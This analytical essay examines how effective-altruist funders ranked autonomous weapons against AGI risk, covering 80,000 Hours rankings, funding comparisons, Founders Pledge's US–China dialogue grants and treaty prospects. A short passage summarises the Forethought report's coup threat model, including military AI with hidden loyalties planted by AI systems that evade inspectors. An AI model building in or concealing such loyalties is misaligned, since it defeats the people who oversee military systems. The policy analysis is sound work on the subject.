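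Bogosian also thought autonomous weapons could make repression harder in some ways. An army that automates its artillery and warships has fewer people to guard the presidential palace, and a missile defence system can't hold back a crowd. Many massacres begin with prejudiced soldiers or police acting beyond their orders, and machines under public control might prevent those. He expected states with autonomous weapons to commit slightly fewer mass killings of their own people. In the comments, though, he conceded that liberal states would be less willing to police their citizens with such weapons, so bad regimes would gain more stability than good ones.

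Bogosian judged that harm and benefit at home were about equally likely, but that the possible harm was more severe. This is hard to reconcile with his first conclusion, because if a harm is as likely as a benefit and much larger, the expected result is bad. Suppose a lasting world dictatorship would be a tenth as bad as the death of all eight billion people. Automation would then have to raise the chance of such a dictatorship by only 0.08 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200, to cancel the 650,000 lives that he later estimated it would save over thirty years. Most robot-backed dictatorships would presumably rule a single country and not last forever, so the true effect could be much smaller. Bogosian's overall verdict depends on this comparison, but he did not attempt it.

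His remedy was a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people under any circumstances. He thought this was feasible because even police use of facial recognition was so controversial in the United States.

### From robot armies to AI-enabled coups

The worry came back in April 2025 in a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the same observation, that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has always been a check on power. It sets out four ways in which someone could use military AI to seize a country:

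- The machines openly answer to one person, perhaps because a head of state insisted on it during a crisis.
- They have a secret loyalty, which the developer's AI systems built into them and inspectors failed to find.
- Someone with far better AI than everyone else hacks many of them at once.
- A company or an official secretly builds a new robot force with AI labour.

A plotter would not need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

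Bogosian argued that machines could be safer than soldiers. In fragile states, soldiers are often the ones who overthrow the government, and machines that obeyed the law might prevent this. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, nearly all of them outside mature democracies. In a stable democracy, however, soldiers' loyalty to the constitution helps prevent coups, and replacing them would remove that protection.

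Forethought did not make a ban on autonomous weapons one of its main recommendations. It wanted several officials, and possibly judges, to share control of military AI, so that no one person could command enough of it to take power. It also wanted armies to use AI from more than one developer, so that a single hidden loyalty could not spread through all their weapons.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since proposed limits closer to Bogosian's. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. He wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch such weapons off, and he would ban all domestic use of them, including by the police, but he accepts them for defence against foreign enemies. The Decoder reports that he raised the same worry in an essay from January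 2026, where he feared that a drone army would leave too few "fingers on the button".

The Future of Life Institute, which Bogosian had criticised, now connects the two subjects as well. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark condemned fully autonomous weapons together with mass surveillance of citizens, and asked lawmakers to set legal limits on both. A treaty from the Geneva talks might not be enough, because the convention there covers armed conflict and not ordinary policing. A ban on making the weapons would also keep them from the police, but a treaty that only restricted their use in war would not.

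Effective altruists now give the danger of a coup much higher priority than they once did. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile based on the Forethought report, explained that military AI could make mutiny against unlawful orders impossible. It recommended safeguards to stop military systems from taking part in coups, such as requiring several people to authorise extreme actions. Hadshar (2025) expanded the profile that December in *Extreme power concentration*. 80,000 Hours now gives the subject its highest priority rating and lists it second among its core problems, after AI systems that seek power for themselves.

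Autonomous weapons did not move up the rankings with it, and 80,000 Hours lists them among neither its core problems nor its emerging ones. The longer profile still describes an automated military coup, but its list of recommended actions no longer has a separate entry for military safeguards. The list concentrates on AI companies, with measures such as training AI to follow the law, checking models for secret loyalties and sharing access to the best systems. The field is also small. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem. In September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

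The reason for this emphasis is that Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts. It therefore treats a coup as a danger of something like AGI, and the weapons as one means of carrying it out. Someone plotting a coup with such AI could also take power by hacking, persuasion or manipulation, without armed robots. But a government might not need AGI to use drones against protesters. One of Bogosian's readers suggested in 2017 that several narrow machines, none of them intelligent enough to have a conscience, could together do the work of an army. That danger could arrive sooner, and work on AI companies would do less to reduce it.

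## Where did effective-altruist funders and advisers place autonomous weapons?

80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy both made advanced AI a top priority in 2016 and explained their reasons at length. Their explanations hardly mentioned autonomous weapons, and neither organisation scored them. The weapons were a low priority partly because the two organisations judged them less important than AGI, and partly because of how they chose what to compare.

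### The 80,000 Hours list

In 2016 80,000 Hours recommended only three areas without qualification: risks from AI, the promotion of effective altruism, and research into priorities. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, it called the rest "sometimes recommended" and listed other areas it had not yet investigated. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation's AI profile mainly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The top-ranked area therefore never really covered armed drones that do exactly what their owners want.

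In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its list, adding AI-enabled power grabs near the top and moving nuclear weapons under great power conflict. Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the revised list with numbers in January. By November, the menu on the 80,000 Hours website had a slightly different order.

| Place | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
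| 1 | Power-seeking AI systems | Loss of control |
| 2 | Extreme power concentration | Extreme power concentration |
| 3 | Engineered pandemics | Engineered pandemics |
| 4 | Emerging challenges | Great power conflict |
| 5 | Great power conflict | Factory farming |
| 6 | Factory farming | Global health |
| 7 | Wild animal suffering | Climate change |
| 8 | Global health | |
| 9 | Climate change | |

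The emerging challenges, which the November menu lists separately, are more speculative problems such as the moral status of digital minds, space governance and catastrophic AI misuse.

Autonomous weapons have no heading of their own, but they appear in two of the profiles. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three, and offers a guess of 0.05% to 2% for the chance that war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century. Autonomous weapons are one of several technologies that could make such a war worse, because AI might command large groups of them too fast for people to negotiate. The profile describes making military AI safer as promising, but says that working directly on risks from AI, bioweapons or nuclear weapons may do more good.

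The profile ends with the five kinds of work its author would most like to see. One is better international control of weapons of mass destruction, which would cover slaughterbots only if governments accepted Aguirre's view that they are such weapons. The other four are expertise in the riskiest relationships between countries, crisis management, foreign policy research, and national control of weapons of mass destruction.

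The other profile, 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, is about weapons that AI might help people invent or build, mainly bioweapons, cyberweapons and technologies nobody has thought of yet. It mentions autonomous weapons as something hackers might gain access to. 80,000 Hours also filed its December 2025 interview with Scharre under this heading.

The closest thing to an official ranking of autonomous weapons is 80,000 Hours' rating of great power conflict, the broader problem that includes them. It rates that problem "recommended", which is lower than the "recommended - highest priority" rating of its 2022 AI profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*.

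This is weak evidence of how dangerous the weapons are. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the exact order of its list is wrong in some ways, and it expects the list to have significant gaps. In April 2025 it also stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to the effects of transformative AI, so a drone that kills with today's software could fall outside its scope however dangerous it is.

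The organisation says its ranking depends most on four beliefs: that AGI could arrive soon and change the world, that existential risks deserve special weight, that future generations count, and that uncertain projects can be worth funding. Without all four, problems related to AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rise. AI would plausibly stay at the top for someone who cared only about people alive today but still expected AGI by 2030, so longtermism alone does not explain why AGI ranks so high.

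### Why Open Philanthropy chose transformative AI

Open Philanthropy took the military uses of AI seriously from the start. In a short 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it considered AI that could manage a country's military operations and strategy. If one nation expected a rival to get such a system, nuclear deterrence might become unstable. Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time, thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy judged that risks of this kind might be as important as losing control of AI.

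Open Philanthropy distinguished this danger from autonomous weapons and said the two had different strategic implications. It treated the weapons mainly as a nearer problem that research on advanced AI might also help with. It also thought campaigning for regulation would be premature, because people did not yet understand the risks or the policy options well.

Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post with the same title, then set out the case for making AI a major priority. He used the three factors:

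- **Importance.** He saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and thought that misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe.
- **Neglectedness.** Only a few small organisations worked on these risks, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research.
- **Tractability.** This had long been his biggest doubt. He changed his mind because transformative AI might come sooner than he had assumed and because researchers had found technical problems they could already work on.

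Karnofsky did not name autonomous weapons, but he wrote that robotics "could have major implications for the future of warfare or policing". He grouped this with self-driving cars among the developments short of transformative AI. These developments interested him, but he thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. One of his principles was to separate lower-stakes risks from the highest-stakes ones and concentrate on the latter.

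Karnofsky did see one use for work on drones, since questions about how to limit their misuse could be a starting point for thinking about the misuse of more powerful AI. Aguirre made a similar argument about precedent four years later, but he wanted governments to reach an agreement, whereas Karnofsky wanted research institutions to analyse the problem. Karnofsky also worried that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated news stories and bad regulation, so it seems unlikely that he would have funded *Slaughterbots*.

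Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* describes a $100,000 grant to the Institute in March 2016. The Institute's main plans for that year were a news operation, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, a conference on AI safety, and travel to other AI conferences, and did not include work on autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy had the most doubts about the nuclear campaign, which aimed to increase the stigma around nuclear weapons. It expected only a weak link between persuading universities to sell their shares and changing attitudes to nuclear policy. The same objection could apply to a campaign to stigmatise killer robots. But Open Philanthropy also thought nuclear advocacy was neglected and needed new voices, and it made the grant.

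### Organisations that never ranked the weapons

Toby Ord published the movement's best-known table of existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The table has no row for autonomous weapons, and readers can't work out from the other rows what number he would have given them. Part of their risk would fall under nuclear war and part, perhaps, under unforeseen risks that people create, which Ord put at 1 in 30.

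Surveys can also leave out autonomous weapons. 80,000 Hours lists eleven worrying scenarios that 1,345 AI researchers rated in a 2024 study. The researchers were not necessarily effective altruists. The scenarios included engineered viruses, dictators who use AI to control their people, and a misaligned system that develops powerful weapons. None was about armies using autonomous weapons, so the researchers could not rate that danger.

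Grants are also hard to interpret because they depend on more than a funder's view of a cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for many small projects, choose among the applications they receive. If either supports little work on weapons, that may be because few people applied. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors, whose own interests also affect where the money goes. And a general grant to the Future of Life Institute doesn't show what the donor thought of its weapons campaign.

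Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* rates a much broader danger than autonomous weapons alone. It groups lethal autonomous weapons with better nuclear weapons, bioweapons, nanotechnology and weapons in space, all of which AI might help to create. It rates the danger of war from such weapons and from competition over AGI as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and notes that war has more precedent than a takeover by AGI.

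Founders Pledge chose four funding priorities for advanced AI: resilience, government capacity, coordination between major global players, and technical safety research. Autonomous weapons were not among them, although Founders Pledge describes AI-enabled warfare as under-funded in its separate research on military AI.

### How much money and how many people

Neither autonomous weapons nor AI safety had much money at first. Open Philanthropy found that the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013 and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in $1.24 million in 2014. Work on AI safety then grew quickly. 80,000 Hours estimated that by 2020 the world was spending around $50 million a year on reducing the worst risks from AI.

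The available figures cover only parts of the work on autonomous weapons. A worldwide total would have to include campaigners, Red Cross lawyers, academics, and perhaps diplomats and military safety testers.

| What the figures measure | AI safety | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute research awards, 2015 | $6.57 million | $136,918 |
| Spending, 2020 | About $50 million worldwide on the worst risks from AI | At most $468,809 by the Future of Life Institute, its total for all causes |
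| People | A few thousand worldwide on the most important challenges from AI, 2026 | An unknown part of about 13,000 who work on great power war |

The 2020 figures give a ratio of more than a hundred to one, but the true ratio was probably much lower, because the weapons figure leaves out Stop Killer Robots and everyone else outside the Institute. Only the 2015 figures come from a single budget, and they show what one funder chose from the applications it received, not what the world spent.

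Estimates of how many people work on AI risk also depend on definitions. The AI profile from 2022 estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the risk of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 work on AI alignment and control. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, includes people working on a wider set of problems and gets a few thousand.

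The figure of 13,000 for great power war comes from assuming that 5% of 250,000 US government employees and 5% of 10,000 researchers work on the relevant issues. This broad count is over 30 times the 400 people that the same profile gives for existential risks from AI. Autonomous weapons look neglected if one counts only campaigners and specialised researchers, but much less so if one also counts every official who tries to keep rival armies from fighting.

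### The formula with both causes in it

To compare the two causes with the three factors, a donor needs three numbers for each:

**cut in existential risk per extra dollar = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed by doubling the work ÷ current yearly spending**

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of an AGI catastrophe is 10%, the world spends $100 million a year on AGI safety, and doubling that work would remove 1% of the chance. Doubling the budget would then cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, an average of 10 in a million for each extra $1 million.

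Suppose autonomous weapons have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, mainly by making a great power war more likely or worse. Suppose also that current spending on the problem is $10 million a year, and that doubling the work would remove 5% of that risk. An extra $1 million would then lower the chance of existential catastrophe by 5 in a million. The same money spent on AGI work would lower it by twice as much. The risk from AGI is a hundred times larger, but under these assumptions weapons work is five times as tractable and ten times as neglected.

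The next table adds Aguirre's argument, left out so far, that a weapons agreement would make AGI easier to govern. Each entry shows how much an extra $1 million reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe, in chances per million.

| Chance of an AGI catastrophe | AGI work | Weapons work with no effect on AGI | Weapons work, if doubling it cuts the AGI risk by 0.05% of its size | Weapons work, if doubling it cuts the AGI risk by 0.1% of its size |
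|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 5 | 20 | 35 |

Someone who puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at 1% should prefer weapons work in every column. At 10%, the two causes tie if doubling weapons work lowers the AGI risk from 10% to 9.995%. No study could detect a change that small, so a donor has to judge whether the precedent would help at all. Weapons work could also raise the AGI risk, as Habryka feared. If doubling weapons work raised that risk from 30% to 30.015%, an extra $1 million for weapons work would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million.

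The result is just as sensitive to the weapons' own risk. The 0.1% above is generous, since it is twice the lowest estimate 80,000 Hours gives for all great power war. In the earlier example in which autonomous weapons slightly raised the chance of nuclear war, they added only 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction. With that figure, the direct benefit of weapons work falls from 5 in a million to 0.05 in a million. AGI work would then do 20 times more good even if the chance of an AGI catastrophe were only 1%, and the case for weapons work would depend almost entirely on its effect on AGI.

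### Reasons for the low place

In 2020 Aguirre had not seen anyone set out the sceptics' argument in detail or in writing, so their reasons come mostly from replies to him and from what funders and advisers wrote about related problems.

The strongest reason for ranking autonomous weapons below AGI is that the stakes are smaller. Karnofsky wanted to work on the risks with the very highest stakes, and even people who worry about military AI often see greater dangers than drones. Maas and colleagues, for example, were more worried about combining AI with nuclear weapons than about swarms. This reason is convincing if the concern is that slaughterbots could be used for massacres, but less convincing if autonomous weapons make a great power war more likely, because the stakes would then be those of the war itself.

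Another reason is that other people already work on the problem. In its profile of great power conflict, 80,000 Hours points out that war hurts almost everyone, so governments have strong reasons to avoid it. It adds that arms companies and some leaders can gain from war or tension. The argument is even weaker for autonomous weapons, because many officials who work to prevent war also want their own country to have the best weapons.

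The third reason is that progress may be hard to make. The same author guesses that reducing the chance of a great power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe, by the same amount. Preventing war would reduce five risks at once, since war could lead to catastrophe through conventional fighting, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI or future technologies. If preventing war is ten times harder and brings five times the benefit, working on the specific risk is still about twice as good. On this estimate, someone two or three times better suited to preventing war should work on that instead.

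It is unclear how much of this penalty applies to autonomous weapons, which are a narrower issue than relations between great powers. But a treaty on them would require the same governments to cooperate, and the failure in Geneva in November 2026 is a reason for pessimism about a global treaty, though a weaker one for pessimism about smaller steps.

Some people also argued that opposing these weapons would lose effective altruists influence with the US government, which they might need when AGI arrives. Aguirre reported this claim and rejected it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that opposition can hurt a company that sells AI to the military. An advocacy group has no military contract to lose, and it may win support in Congress or among the public even as it annoys the Pentagon. If true, the claim would give some organisations a good reason to stay out of the debate,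 but it wouldn't show that the problem is unimportant.

### Less speculative, and already here

Riley Simmons-Edler, an AI researcher at Harvard, thinks that autonomous weapons get too little attention. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that the weapons had recently received little attention compared with the risks from superintelligent AGI, although they require "fewer assumptions about the course of technological development".

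A catastrophe caused by AGI requires that someone builds AGI, that it pursues the wrong goals or obeys the wrong people, and that nobody can stop it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes offensive wars politically easier, a danger that does not require machines more intelligent than people.

Simmons-Edler, Jean Dong and others developed the argument in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). They list 26 AI-enabled military systems, 15 of which they describe as deployed. They give fairly ordinary examples of what could go wrong, such as software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests misidentifying them in a desert, or a border patrol robot mistaking warning shots for an attack and returning fire. Governments that don't know how good a rival's weapons are may overspend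 as a precaution, and may look for conflicts in which to test their own.

The list includes any system in which modern AI is necessary and helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force, even if a person approves each strike, so it is not a count of autonomous weapons. Israel's Lavender software qualifies, although it is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The radar-seeking Harpy is one by that definition, but the list excludes it because its simple tracking is predictable. The evidence that militaries already use AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that machines are choosing whom to kill.

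A danger that requires fewer assumptions is more probable, but this has a limited effect on its expected harm. If the chance of an AGI catastrophe is 10%, a harm that is certain to happen is only ten times as likely. A catastrophe that kills all eight billion people is 80,000 times larger than a drone massacre that kills 100,000, so its expected toll is still 8,000 times higher. To change the ranking on these grounds, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would need to show that autonomous weapons make a very large war substantially more likely, or that the chance of an AGI catastrophe is far below 10%.

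Their argument is more persuasive to donors who distrust small or uncertain probabilities. Researchers can study how a targeting system fails in a desert, and an army can correct the failure. Evidence about how future AGI will behave is less direct. 80,000 Hours admits that its list reflects controversial choices, including its willingness to support work with very uncertain effects.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues do not want donors to fund a campaign for a total ban on autonomous weapons. They say in their conference slides that armies already have too many of these weapons and find them too useful to give up. Weapons that governments ban tend to be both inhumane and ineffective. They would rather have limits on development, use and autonomy, so that the machines assist human-operated weapons without replacing them. Funders who gave autonomous weapons a higher priority would therefore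 not necessarily give more money to Stop Killer Robots.

### What faster AI progress changes

Rapid progress in AI during 2026 makes both dangers more pressing. If AGI is closer, people have less time to learn how to control it, and anyone who thought a catastrophe unlikely this century has reason to reconsider. Researchers can also test their methods on systems more like the ones they fear, so the work is more tractable than it seemed to Karnofsky in 2016.

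The forum post *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI with superhuman skill in a narrow field such as robotics engineering could help people build cheap drone swarms. Competition over AI might also lead to war, because a country that expects its rival to pull ahead may prefer to strike early. Both effects increase the danger from autonomous weapons without requiring AGI.

But faster progress weakens some of the arguments for working on the weapons first. Turchin's drone scenario depends on AGI arriving late. If AGI arrives within a few years, its outcome may determine what happens with the weapons. Aguirre's precedent would also come too late if a treaty took ten years to negotiate and AGI arrived in five, although the experience of negotiating might still help governments prepare.

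Neglectedness now favours autonomous weapons more than it did. If the number of people working on risks from AI has grown tenfold since 2022, as the rough counts suggest, then by the formula each additional person is about a tenth as valuable, other things being equal. In the illustration, a tenfold rise in AGI spending would reduce the benefit of an extra $1 million from 10 chances in a million to 1 in a million, compared with 5 in a million for weapons. If the chance of catastrophe also rose from 10% to 30%, the benefit would still be only 3 in a million. AGI would regain its lead only if work on it also became more tractable.

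Effective altruists have begun to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, mainly because of the dispute over Anthropic's models. The EA Forum's page on the subject lists 27 posts. Fifteen are from 2026, including ten from February, most of which are about Anthropic and the Pentagon. The most popular post arguing that the weapons themselves should be a higher priority is still Aguirre's, from 2020.

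## Should donors back a treaty or talks between the military powers?

The Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Christian Ruhl (2022) agreed that military AI was dangerous and that work to reduce the danger was short of money, but he thought a legally binding ban was a poor use of donations. He instead advised donors who rely on Founders Pledge to fund research and confidence-building measures among the states most likely to build the weapons.

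### Ruhl's case

Ruhl called autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", or roughly a risk factor. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which summarizes his work, lists the threats as great power war, nuclear war and AGI. Aguirre had also argued, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, that the weapons make war more likely, so he and Ruhl disagreed mainly about the remedy.

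Ruhl saw several ways military AI could multiply these threats. Machines may escalate a fight before people can step in, as Aguirre also feared. People may also trust a machine over other evidence, a habit called automation bias. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British jet and an American one after the system mistook them for missiles. Automation bias is also a danger with early-warning software that controls no weapon, which is why Ruhl wrote about military AI in general.

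Complexity is another danger, because systems that work well in separate tests can cause accidents when they interact. Finally, armies that compete over AI may test less for fear of falling behind. If they do the same with much more capable systems, their competition will make AGI more dangerous too.

Ruhl considered the subject neglected, despite a film about it with 70 million views, because the largest organisations worked mostly on humanitarian questions. He said that too few people studied escalation and automation bias, and that they had even less funding. He also argued that a ban, the best-known remedy, was not the most tractable one, so the publicity had not led to funding for better remedies.

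The last point is more about tractability than neglect, and it depends on whether he has judged the ban correctly. The other two points depend on leaving out the government officials whom 80,000 Hours counted.

Ruhl advised donors to concentrate on strategic risks, including the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability, and to work with the key states before trying to include everyone, perhaps starting with talks between two countries. Unlike a ban, confidence-building measures would let those states keep something useful and only use it more carefully. Ruhl thought such measures had a good record with weapons that armies want to keep.

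### Two uncrewed boats in the South China Sea

In 2023 Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave CNAS $100,000 to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". The idea resembles the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to stop harassing each other's ships. On Founders Pledge's advice, the German donation organisation Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for a workshop to test the idea.

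Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes an exercise in which officials, officers, academics and people from AI companies played out a crisis under different sets of rules. In the scenario, set in 2030, China holds live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands, the United States sends forces to support the Philippines, and both have many autonomous boats and aircraft in the area.

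The United States and China agreed in 2014 on rules for encounters between their ships. The rules take their definition of a military vessel partly from the UN law of the sea, under which a warship has a commanding officer and a crew, so they seem not to cover an American and a Chinese uncrewed boat on a collision course. Both governments could begin by declaring that the rules apply to uncrewed vessels too.

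The two governments could then agree on a signal that shows whether a boat is steering itself, keep such boats out of certain waters, and set up a hotline for accidents. The boldest proposal was a "shoot second" policy, under which an armed autonomous system may return fire but must never fire first. Either government could adopt it alone, since CNAS (2021) had pointed out that confidence-building measures can be unilateral.

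An example with invented numbers shows why the policy might help. Suppose the two navies' boats meet 1,000 times a year, and each boat has a 1 in 1,000 chance per meeting of misclassifying the other's approach as an attack. If the boats may fire first, shooting starts about twice a year. If they may only return fire, shooting starts only when a boat falsely detects fire from the other. If each boat makes that error once in 100,000 meetings, shooting starts about once in fifty years.

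Neither side could check that the other was keeping its promise, because the difference between a remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one is software, which nobody can inspect from a distance, so the workshop dealt with all uncrewed systems together. In a war each side would also jam the other's communications, so a boat that normally has a remote pilot might have to act by itself. The measure could prevent a war that neither government wants, but it would do little against a government that plans a surprise attack.

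At the end of the workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. This was only an impression, but it supports Ruhl's claim that few people worked on the subject.

### Where the money went

Most of the later grants paid for unofficial Track II dialogues. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists several early ones. The amounts for later grants come from Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, its *2025 Impact Report* and its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page. The fund made some of the grants, and donors advised by Founders Pledge made others.

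| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Rules for uncrewed and autonomous weapons | $200,000, half of it from Effektiv Spenden |
| Brookings | US–China talks on AI | $100,000 |
| Carnegie China | US–China talks | $100,000 |
| INHR and CACDA | US–China talks on AI and biology | €115,000 |
| Pacific Forum, 2023 | US–China talks on nuclear weapons | $200,000 |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 2024 | A forum to coordinate unofficial talks | $429,000 |
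| Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | US–China competition over advanced AI | $300,000, shared with other donors |
| INHR, 2025 | Talks on AI, biology and AGI | $200,000 |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Planning for US–China talks on AGI | $140,000 |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR, 2026 | Talks on AI and nuclear risks | $100,000 |

In 2025 the fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects, about 55% of it for diplomatic talks. None of the ten had autonomous weapons as its stated subject. The fund's own $100,000 for the CNAS study was less than 3% of the $3.57 million it had granted by the end of that year. This fits Ruhl's advice to put strategic risks first, and some of the talks touch on the weapons. The Brookings dialogue, for example, helped both sides agree on what "autonomy" means. But someone who gives to the fund because of slaughterbots will mostly pay for discussions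 of nuclear weapons, biology and AGI.

Founders Pledge argues that the talks are useful because the participants report back to their governments. Participants can suggest ideas that officials could not risk proposing, or work out technical details that diplomats don't have time for. Each session costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000.

The best recent example of unofficial talks helping is from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that the Pentagon learned of this fear through such talks. General Mark Milley then telephoned his Chinese counterpart to reassure him. The story rests largely on one unnamed person's account, but it describes a specific message that reached someone who could act on it.

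### Did the talks lead to the Biden–Xi statement?

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this before. Founders Pledge wrote in 2026 that it was proud to have funded the AI dialogues that "preceded" the statement, and called the commitment "the product of years of patient, often boring work". Calling the commitment a product of that work is a much stronger claim, because the dialogues could have preceded the statement without causing it.

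Some evidence supports the stronger claim. A speaker at Brookings (2025) said that human control of nuclear launch had emerged as common ground in Brookings's talks with experts from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The subject matches, and the participants had ways to reach their governments.

But the governments were also dealing with the question directly. According to RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, the United States had made the commitment itself in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official urged China to match it. In 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* discussed a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the two presidents were about to pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads. Xi may have agreed because American diplomats kept asking.

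He also gave up little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country's policy depended on the other's. The statement also leaves a lot open. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that the two sides look for red lines.

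Founders Pledge's share of the credit is even smaller. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the dialogue as seven years old, so it began about three years before Ruhl's report. A $100,000 grant pays for at most one session at the usual prices.

*Theories of Change* itself warns that self-promotion makes such claims hard to judge. Its best historical case suggests that credit from government officials would be better evidence. During the Cold War, scientists from both sides met at the Pugwash conferences and proposed monitoring nuclear tests with sealed earthquake detectors instead of inspectors. Governments never used the detectors, but the idea helped revive deadlocked talks that led to the 1963 test ban. Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with the breakthrough.

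The equivalent for Lima would be testimony from a Chinese or American official who handled the text and can say what the dialogue changed. Dated documents could also help if they showed that wording from a session appeared in a government briefing before Beijing shifted its position. Crediting Founders Pledge would also require evidence that the session it paid for would not have happened without its money.

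The value of the grant depends heavily on how much credit it deserves for the statement. Suppose the statement lowered the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people by one in a million, saving 1,000 lives on average. If the grant deserves 1% of the credit, it saved ten lives at $10,000 each. The cost per life would be $1,000 if it deserves 10%, and $100,000 if it deserves 0.1%.

### What a treaty could do without the great powers

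Supporters of a treaty can reply that a ban may influence countries that never join it. Once most states have outlawed a weapon, allies may refuse to have it on their territory, and companies may decide to stop making it. The United States did not join the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, yet in 2016 the American manufacturer Textron stopped making its cluster bomb. Orders had fallen, and the company complained that the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

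Stigma against a weapon can fail. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and the following year it sent anti-personnel mines. The war had made both weapons useful enough to outweigh the embarrassment of supplying them. Attack drones are already useful in that war, so a treaty is unlikely to make all autonomous weapons shameful. It has a better chance with weapons that target people by face or ethnicity, which few governments would want to defend in public.

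The other objection to Ruhl's approach is that it leaves out many of the people the weapons might kill. An agreement about boats in the South China Sea would not protect a minority whose own government buys slaughterbots. Talks between the United States and China would also exclude most of the smaller states that worried Aguirre. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, noticed resentment at a UN conference in 2026. He told a Brookings podcast that countries with fewer resources feel they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI".

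Founders Pledge answers that policies adopted by the most powerful states tend to spread, and that inviting everyone makes agreement less likely. That is reasonable for rules about encounters at sea, which other navies can copy. It is less reassuring when the danger is a government attacking its own people, because that government has no reason to copy limits the great powers adopted to avoid fighting each other.

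### Support for a treaty, and the Geneva decision

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2025, 164 states, about 85% of the UN's members, voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Such resolutions are not binding, and by November 2025 only 46 states had said they were ready to negotiate.

That group grew during 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, reports that 50 states, led by Ireland and including France and Germany, called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. The Red Cross counted more than 70 states that favoured starting negotiations.

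Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the highest figure, from midway through the CCW's review conference in November. Jurist describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a looser test than the one used to reach the figure of 46, so some of the apparent growth may come from different counting methods.

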